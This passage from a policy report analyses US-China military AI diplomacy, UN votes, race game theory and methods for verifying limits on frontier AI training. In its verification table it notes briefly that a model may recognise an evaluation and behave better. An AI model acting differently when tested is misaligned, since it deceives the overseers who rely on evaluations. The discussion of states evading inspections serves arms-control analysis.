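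Two months later in Lima, Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This suggests that China will more readily accept a narrow promise about that decision than a broad one that also covers warning and planning systems, though it may have had other objections to the Seoul text.

The most recent REAIM summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed its text, which affirms human responsibility for AI weapons and calls for clear chains of command, risk assessments, testing and training. Neither the United States nor China endorsed it, so the summits have lost the support of the two governments whose support matters most.

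| Text | Support | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | 58 states by late 2024 | Wrote it | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| REAIM, The Hague, 2023 | About 60 states | Endorsed | Endorsed | Not invited |
| REAIM, Seoul, 2024 | About 60 states | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| REAIM, A Coruña, 2026 | 35 states | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
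| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, 2024 | 166 for, 3 against, 15 abstaining | For | Abstained | Against |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, 2025 | 164 for, 6 against, 7 abstaining | Against | Abstained | Against |
| UN resolution on military AI, 2025 | 167 for, 5 against, 5 abstaining | Against | Apparently for | Against |
| UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, 2025 | 118 for, 9 against, 44 abstaining | Against | Not among the 9 against | Against |

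### Votes in the General Assembly

Austria has led a UN resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The United States voted for the first one in committee, while China abstained, according to *Large majority against killer robots* (2023). The United States also voted for the 2024 resolution. Russia voted against it, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024). In 2025 the United States voted against that year's resolution.

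The 2025 resolution requires little of states. It stresses the role of humans in the use of force and warns that autonomous weapons could cause miscalculation and lower the threshold for conflict. It calls on states to finish drafting the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The group wants a treaty and was disappointed that the resolution did not demand one. The American vote therefore probably reflects the administration's general hostility to global AI rules more than an objection to any specific duty in the resolution.

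Few other governments have followed the change in American policy. The number of states voting in favour in committee fell from 161 in 2024 to 156 in 2025, then rose to 163 in 2026 (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

The Netherlands introduced a broader resolution on military AI, which had 63 co-sponsors at the time, according to a United Nations transcript. It called only for three days of informal discussions in Geneva in 2026. The United States and Russia still voted against it, as did Burundi, Israel and North Korea, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. China neither voted against it nor abstained.

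On the same day, 1 December 2025, the Assembly demanded human control and oversight of the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France voted against this, although all three had promised to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. They probably objected because the demand covers far more than launch orders and its wording treats human control as a stopgap until states eliminate nuclear weapons. Russia also voted against it, so four of the five permanent members of the Security Council were opposed.

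These votes cut across the governance blocs. Brazil, Cuba, Kazakhstan and Venezuela, all founding members of WAICO, co-sponsored the 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons with Austria, Belgium, Ireland and New Zealand. A government's sense of threat seems to matter more than its bloc. The countries that abstained in 2024 included Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine, which all had reason to want any weapon that might stop a Russian army. In 2025, Poland was the only one of these six that still abstained.

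China's abstentions reflect a position between the two camps. Since 2018 it has said it favours a ban on fully autonomous weapons, but it defines them very narrowly. In a 2022 paper it described unacceptable weapons as lethal, free of human control throughout a mission, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Because few generals would want a weapon that nobody could stop, a ban limited to weapons with all of these features would leave China free to build almost anything it is likely to need.

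### The weapons convention

Negotiations on a possible treaty on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties include the United States, China and Russia. They have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, and in 2019 they all accepted the principle that humans must remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons, but they have not agreed on what that requires of a particular weapon.

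The main proposal has two tiers. States would ban autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully, such as ones whose effects a commander cannot predict, and would regulate the rest, for example by limiting where and for how long a weapon may search for targets. Before the review conference in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted the supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

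The convention works by consensus, so 98 states were not enough. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* names Israel as another opponent and attributes the weaker outcome mainly to Russia. Neither report lists China among the opponents, which may mean Beijing was content to let others do the blocking.

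The conference ended with a compromise. A group of government experts will write an agreement in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass was also half empty, according to Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted treaty negotiations to begin by the end of 2026, when he leaves office.

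The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate. Three days later its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, told the Security Council that no weapon should put fighting beyond human control (ICRC, 2026). Bessent had said almost the same thing on television the day before the conference ended. The United States accepts the principle when it can decide how to apply it, but resists a treaty that would let other states judge its compliance.

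Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention, as states did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 after the convention had failed to. Those treaties still affect the way many armies fight, but the United States, China and Russia have joined neither. A treaty on autonomous weapons without those three would not cover the drones near the reef.

### When is a human really in control?

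Armed forces often distinguish three levels of human control over weapons. With a human "in the loop", a weapon cannot attack until a person approves the target. With a human "on the loop", the weapon attacks by itself, but a person supervises it and can stop it. With a human "out of the loop", nobody can intervene in time. A 2023 Pentagon directive sets a standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, without requiring any one of these arrangements. That judgment can be a decision about each target or a decision to switch on a ship's missile defences for the night.

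A person who must approve each strike may still exercise little judgment. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait mistook a British Tornado jet for an incoming missile. The crew had about a minute to decide, trusted the system's classification and fired, killing both airmen. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 quoted intelligence officers who said they had spent about 20 seconds checking each human target that an AI system had marked in Gaza, mostly to confirm that it was a man. The Israeli army replied that its analysts were required to examine each target independently.

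Effective judgment requires time, independent information and the freedom to refuse. Petrov knew the satellite system was new and thought a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles, so he could check the warning against information from outside the system. An officer cannot do that when the only evidence is a confidence score on a screen, and has little reason to try when superiors expect 200 approved targets a day.

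Outsiders can hardly tell whether a drone waits for human approval before it strikes. The same aircraft may do either, depending on a software setting, and the strikes look identical in satellite photographs. Even a complete record of approvals could be misleading. If an officer approved 99% of the targets a system proposed, the system may have been very accurate, or the officer may have stopped checking them. The officer's own commanders might not know which, and a rival government would be even less likely to find out.

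### Are the pledges worth anything?

Sceptics say such pledges prove little because they require little of the governments that make them. Neither Washington nor Beijing had to withdraw a weapon or show anyone its procedures after Lima. Both already wanted to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons, so neither could learn from the other's compliance how it would treat a promise that put it at a disadvantage. The 2026 understanding is weaker still while only one government describes it. A country that fears losing a war could also drop the human approval step overnight, and its opponent might learn of the change only from the speed of the attacks.

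Defenders see the pledges as a basis for later rules. In 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The declaration set no limits on weapons, but it was useful while both leaders wanted an agreement, and they went on to sign the 1987 missile treaty. The history also supports the sceptics. Russia repeated the declaration with the other four recognised nuclear powers in January 2022, but this did not restrain it from invading Ukraine the next month and putting its nuclear forces on alert as a threat.

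The sceptics are right that these pledges are poor evidence of what either military will do, but a pledge can still make it legitimate for one side to question the other. *China and the US agree* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. After a clash like the one near the reef, an American officer could use such a line to ask whether a person had ordered the missile. A Chinese officer might otherwise treat the question as prying into how the weapon works, but a shared pledge would give the officer a reason to answer. If the answer was that the system had fired by itself, both sides could have grounds to stop.

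That requires China to acknowledge the promise. Trump and Xi could settle this at the G20 summit in Miami by publishing the same sentence in English and Chinese, as Biden and Xi did in 2024. Their officials could then define "major" and "involved", and the experts in Geneva could use those definitions in their own work before 2028.

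## Why is a binding agreement hard, and could one be verified?

A binding agreement on frontier AI is hard to reach because each government could gain by breaking it in secret, and because the US and Chinese governments seem to disagree about how dangerous a race would be. Verification would make cheating riskier. Inspectors could soon count the chips in a declared data centre, and satellites can find most large undeclared ones. Checking what the chips are doing without exposing a company's secrets still needs years of engineering, and a small team working on better algorithms is almost impossible to detect.

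### A game between two states

Suppose the United States and China each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to restrain their AI developers or to race. The numbers show what each outcome is worth to each country if nothing goes wrong.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 3 each | United States 0, China 4 |
| **United States races** | United States 4, China 0 | 1 each |

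If a race by either country also carries a probability p of a disaster that leaves both with a payoff of 0, then racing alone is worth 4(1 − p) on average and mutual racing is worth 1 − p. Mutual restraint is still worth 3.

If p is 0.1, racing alone is worth 3.6, which beats the 3 from mutual restraint. If the rival races, racing is worth 0.9 and restraint is worth 0. Each government therefore races, whatever it expects the other to do, and both end up with 0.9 when they could have had 3. The game is a prisoner's dilemma like this whenever p is below 1/4.

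If p is 0.5, racing alone is worth only 2, compared with 3 for mutual restraint, so a government should restrain itself if it expects the other side to do the same. If it expects the other side to race, it should still race, because racing is then worth 0.5 and restraint is worth 0. The choice now depends on how much each government trusts the other. If q is the probability that the other side restrains itself, restraint is worth 3q and racing is worth 2q + 0.5(1 − q), so restraint is better when q is above 1/3. For any p above 1/4, the threshold is (1 − p)/(3p), so a government that puts p at 0.3 needs to be about 78% sure that the other side will restrain itself.

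Inspections could help even when p is low. Suppose again that p is 0.1, and that inspectors might catch a secret race early enough for the other country to start racing too. A government that cheats gets 0.9 if it is caught in time and 3.6 if it isn't, while one that complies gets 3. Cheating therefore has a lower expected payoff than complying once the chance of early detection is above about 22%.

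Unlike the players in this game, real governments choose repeatedly, can restrain themselves partly, and may disagree about what counts as restraint. The game also assumes that the two countries are equals, although the United States is ahead, and that a country loses everything if it alone shows restraint. It uses the same p whether one country races or both do, although two hurried programmes are probably more dangerous than one. It also leaves out the companies that build the models.

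### What published models add

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a race in which each team has some level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety builds the AI first, and the probability that the AI works safely equals that team's safety level. The model also includes enmity, which measures how much a team minds losing. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

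Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, and dropping all precautions helps a team as much as going from the lowest skill level to the highest. If no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself, the paper's formulas give a 50% chance of disaster. With five teams, the chance is 80%. With two teams, halving the enmity reduces the chance to zero.

In the model, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if the two teams know each other's skill, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. This suggests that inspectors should report whether a country is keeping to a limit and reveal as little as possible about how good its AI systems are. The model doesn't include agreements, so the result is not an argument against inspections in general.

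*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds the question of how long a country would have to respond to cheating. In its main example, one country is six months behind the other. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because most of its progress comes from the leader's discoveries and it has less to learn from them as the gap closes. During a joint pause, the leader would therefore have 12 months to notice a secret programme and respond before the follower caught up.

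The response time shrinks because both countries keep adding computing power during the pause. A secret programme catches up in 8.6 months if it starts after one year, but in 5.7 months if it starts after two. Inspectors therefore have to find a later programme sooner after it starts, which costs more. In the example, the agreement stops being worth its cost after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to nearly 32 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

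At the start of the pause, a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time is enough to make cheating unprofitable. But a government that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time, so a country that feared catastrophe would want a much higher chance of catching it.

Gan also finds that agreements are harder between near-equals. A follower that matches the leader's computing power but is six months behind catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If a race would probably end in catastrophe, a leader that catches the follower cheating may prefer to keep waiting, so the threat to resume racing would not deter cheating.

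These numbers are illustrations, since Gan chose, without evidence, how much governments value each outcome. Gan's assumption that computing power doubles every six months is realistic, though. Emberson measures nearly the same rate worldwide in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that fear of sabotage could restrain states. They expect a state to disable a rival's AI project rather than accept a large disadvantage, and they call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In the game, sabotage lowers the value of racing alone. If China could reliably shut down an American project with a cyberattack, Washington would gain little from racing in secret.

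In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) think deterrence is promising but doubt it could do more than slow AI down for a while. They also warn of escalation. If developers protected their projects well against hackers and saboteurs, only the threat of a missile strike would be left, a situation they consider dangerously unstable.

Sabotage also requires good information about its target. Governments can count missile silos by satellite, but an AI breakthrough may be a new training method that leaves no trace outside the building. A government that cannot tell how close its rival is may strike too early or too late. The damage may also be short-lived, as Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites a frontier data centre that took only about four months to build. Sabotage therefore looks like a poor substitute for an agreement, though fear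 of it gives both governments another reason to want one.

### Where the United States and China stand

The two governments may well disagree about p. Trump is more dismissive of the danger than Xi, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). In the game, one sceptical government is enough to cause a race. If the United States puts p at 0.1 and China puts it at 0.5, the United States races whatever China does, and China races because it expects the United States to.

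Winning an AI race may also matter less to China than many Americans assume. Chan (2026) told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI that can match people at most mental work. If that is right, China would give up less by agreeing to restraint. American officials would still want evidence, because a government that was racing would have good reason to deny it.

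The gap in computing power between the US and China makes it hard to write equal terms. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres has the capacity of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, a chip that analysts use as a common unit. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Huawei's chips will provide about 1/25 of the total computing power of Nvidia's, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026).

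China would probably reject a freeze at present levels because it would lock in the American lead, and the United States would probably reject an equal ceiling on total computing power because it would have to give up most of what it has. A limit on the size of a single training run would be easier to accept, because both countries could train models up to that limit. At 40% of peak speed, the chips at Horinger could perform 10²⁶ operations, a common threshold for frontier models, in about five weeks.

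American officials describe chip controls as a security measure, while Beijing sees them as containment. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the controls were not part of the September talks. An analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations defends the controls on the grounds that selling China three million H200 chips in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. In Gan's model, a weaker follower gives the leader longer to respond to cheating, which is one argument for the controls. But Chinese negotiators have little reason to sign an agreement that makes China's weakness permanent, so they will probably ask for chips in return for inspections.

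Accusations of copying add to the distrust; the hearing at which Chan spoke was entitled "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". One disputed practice is distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) lists a crackdown on distillation among the pressures that could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. Such a crackdown could matter more than chip controls. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader adds 2.9 months to its catch-up time, while halving the growth of its research capacity adds only 1.3 months. Americans who believe that China steals models will be reluctant to let Chinese inspectors near the computers that store them.

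Private developers hold the models and most of the evidence, but they would not be parties to a treaty. Some have made voluntary offers. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Anthropic's chief science officer welcomed the idea the next month (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its own risk teams, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. A company under commercial pressure could withdraw such offers.

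Even friendly evaluators run into secrecy. Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers. Anthropic would presumably show far less to a Chinese official than to METR, an American non-profit with no models to sell.

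### What could an agreement limit?

Negotiators first have to turn a goal such as "keep AI under human control" into claims that somebody can check. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western scholars, treats this as a central task. An agreement could limit four things, and each limit has its own weakness.

| Limit on | What inspectors check | Main weakness |
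|---|---|---|
| Chips | How many advanced chips each country has, and where | Does not show what the chips are doing |
| Training runs | How many operations went into each model | Better algorithms achieve more with fewer operations |
| Deployments | Which models serve large numbers of users | A developer can still use a dangerous model internally |
| Tests | Whether a model passed an agreed test before release | A model may recognise the test and behave better |

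A good agreement would combine several of these. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that developers must test whether a model makes weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain, and must deal with any serious risk before releasing the model widely. Inspectors would then have to confirm that the model in use is the same one that passed the test. The paper covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months, which excludes universities and small companies.

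### Inspecting a declared data centre

Suppose the two governments agree that nobody will train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and an American company declares a data centre in Ohio with 50,000 chips. Verification could work as follows.

1. Count the chips. Inspectors record the chips, install cameras and watch the gates so that nobody can move hardware in or out unnoticed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates this kind of gate monitoring as highly feasible within two years, and the START nuclear treaty set a precedent for it.

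2. Record the work. The company logs every job, including the chips, hours and model involved. The log stays in the building in encrypted form. Inspectors get only a digital fingerprint of it, which would no longer match if the company changed the log later.

3. Check the total. Power meters and other sensors estimate how much work the chips have done. If the logged jobs explain only 80% of it, the company has to account for the rest.

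4. Check a sample. Inspectors pick a short stretch of the logged training at random. A small computer cluster that both governments have secured repeats it and compares the result with the log. The inspectors learn whether the two match and nothing else about the model.

5. Separate training from everyday use. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would allow inspectors to limit how fast chips exchange data. Training a large model keeps thousands of chips in constant communication, while answering users' questions needs much smaller groups.

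Only some of the methods for verifying an agreement are ready. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Governments could start on the last three now, though it is unclear how well these would work against a state that chose its staff for loyalty.

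The technical layers need much more research before they could stop a determined cheat. A company might, for instance, design its code and data to fool the sample check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) similarly concludes that neither meters built into chips nor mathematical proofs that a training run followed the rules are good enough yet to support a treaty.

Companies' own computing records are another source of evidence. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each developer log all its computing and publish the share used for research on stronger models. In their example, a slowdown cuts that share from 66% to 20%. They concede their basic method could not withstand serious attempts to cheat, but think further safeguards could limit the error to about 6%.

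### Finding an undeclared one

A country could obey every rule at its known data centres and train its best model at a hidden one. Satellites are the main defence against this. Using satellite images of data centres at Horinger, Cottier and Bye identified the cooling equipment on the roofs, estimated how much heat it could remove, and from that estimated how many chips the buildings could hold. In some images they could also tell that the fans were turning. Their estimate has a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, which is precise enough to find a large site but not to enforce an exact limit on chips.

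Smaller sites are much harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites can detect most facilities with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents, although this figure rests on a single study. A site with 1,000 needs about as much cooling as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container. If a government deliberately hides its sites, inspectors cannot rule out even ones with 10,000 to 100,000, so they could in principle miss another site like Horinger.

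A hidden site of 10,000 H100s would take about a month to perform 10²⁵ operations and more than nine months to perform 10²⁶, again at 40% of peak speed. A higher limit therefore gives whistleblowers and intelligence agencies much more time to expose a violation, but it also permits more powerful models.

Existing chips are hard to account for. Public sources link 15.7 million of the world's about 20 million frontier AI chips to particular companies. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others, leaving perhaps a million untraced. New chips are easier to follow because Taiwan's TSMC manufactures almost all the advanced processors, and only a few companies supply the memory and machines needed to produce them. China's own chip factories would also have to admit inspectors.

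### Why better algorithms weaken the limits

Kaplan writes that recent growth in AI capabilities has come more from better algorithms than from extra computing power. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. The agreement in the Ohio example would not have stopped any of those models.

Suppose better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. A dangerous model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 33,000 next year, 11,000 the year after and 3,700 in the third year. By then the project would be too small for satellites to find reliably. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but each reduction would subject more companies to the rules and make inspections more expensive.

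One alternative is to limit what models can do. Pachocki suggested basing limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Unlike a count of operations, it reflects improvements in algorithms. But it doesn't capture gains from the second stage, reinforcement learning, where models learn much of their skill at coding and science. A developer could stay within the limit and still produce a far more capable model.

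Governments could also restrict the research itself. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible measures, from rewards for whistleblowers to sting operations. But small-scale research would be hard to detect. Developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips for about half the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and no known method could reliably find every cluster of that size. Only some tens of thousands of people currently have the skills to advance frontier AI, so inspectors would know whom to interview. That advantage will fade as AI systems do more of the research.

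Limits on computing power would still slow this research, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as depending on both researchers and their computing power for experiments. By its formula, halving that computing power without cutting staff slows progress by about 27%. An agreement on computing power could therefore gain time, but its limits would need regular revision.

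### False alarms and cheating

Suppose inspectors run 1,000 sample checks a year on honest companies and 1% show a mismatch by accident, producing ten false alarms. If there is also one real violation, and the checks have a 50% chance of catching it, fewer than one alarm in 20 will be genuine on average, so a treaty that treated every mismatch as a breach would soon collapse.

The inspectors should therefore start by asking for an explanation, then repeat the check and visit at short notice if doubts remain. Independent evidence would help them judge a failed check, which means little by itself but is much more serious if the power meters also show unexplained activity and an employee has reported a secret project. The treaty also needs a rule for governments that refuse access, since keeping inspectors out is the simplest way to cheat. Baker and colleagues suggest making refusal itself a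 violation.

All this may take too long. In Gan's example, a two-month delay between discovering a secret programme and responding to it shortens the period in which the agreement is worth having from 19 months to about 11.

Governments will also want a way to leave or end the agreement. Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, based on how quickly a country could build a large data centre, and a new organisation to decide when it is safe to relax the limits. Earlier treaties offer little guidance on that decision because none of those Finke surveyed, which include START and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, specifies conditions for ending the whole agreement.

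### Lessons from nuclear and chemical inspections

Nuclear inspectors can check compliance by measuring physical things. The 1987 missile treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Inspectors could tell them apart with radiation detectors because the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one. Inspectors have no equivalent instrument for AI. They can count the operations used to train a model, but no measurement of its internal workings would convince all experts that it is safe.

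The nuclear treaties also show that verification can be useful without being perfect. The criteria in a 1989 American assessment of START, which Gan cites, were whether the United States could collect the right information, judge how much a violation mattered and respond in time. Small violations were tolerable if they could not change the military balance. An AI treaty could likewise tolerate a hidden site too small to train a dangerous model.

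Chemical inspections are a closer match, because ordinary factories use substances that could also go into weapons. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors visit commercial plants and can interview staff, but companies may shield trade secrets. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the other government has no right to refuse. Scher notes that no government has ever used this power, perhaps because demanding an inspection is a public accusation that may prove wrong. For the largest data centres, permanent inspectors may work better. American regulators have stationed them at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978.

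The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran a huge secret biological weapons programme for years. Research on algorithms resembles biology more than nuclear engineering, since a few skilled people can do it with ordinary equipment. An AI treaty could therefore have fairly strong checks on large data centres and much weaker ones on research.

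### How much verification does each level need?

Most forms of coordination need much less than a treaty. The table shows how these methods apply to the five levels of coordination, from exchanging views to verified limits.

| Level | What a government needs to check | Means |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanging views | Nothing | None |
| Warning of incidents | Whether a warning is true | Technical details in the warning, compared with its own network records |
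| Sharing test methods | Whether a test gives the same result elsewhere | Both countries run it on the same open-weight model |
| Parallel restraint | Whether the other side is openly breaking its promise | Satellites, intelligence, whistleblowers and outside evaluators |
| Verified limits | Chips, training runs and hidden sites | Chip counts and gate monitoring soon, checks on training after more research |

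Washington and Beijing could each try limiting its own very large training runs, using the means they already have. Each could watch the other's biggest data centres by satellite and publish audits of its own developers. This would not expose a well-hidden project or show exactly what a known data centre was training. It might still be enough if both governments thought a race was dangerous, because each would then need only moderate confidence that the other was holding back.

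Verifying limits on AI requires tools that the American and Chinese governments both trust, and engineers could start building them before anyone negotiates a treaty. They could choose an ordinary data centre that holds no valuable models, in a third country such as Singapore, and install power meters and a cluster that checks samples of the computing work. Teams from both countries could then take turns trying to cheat.
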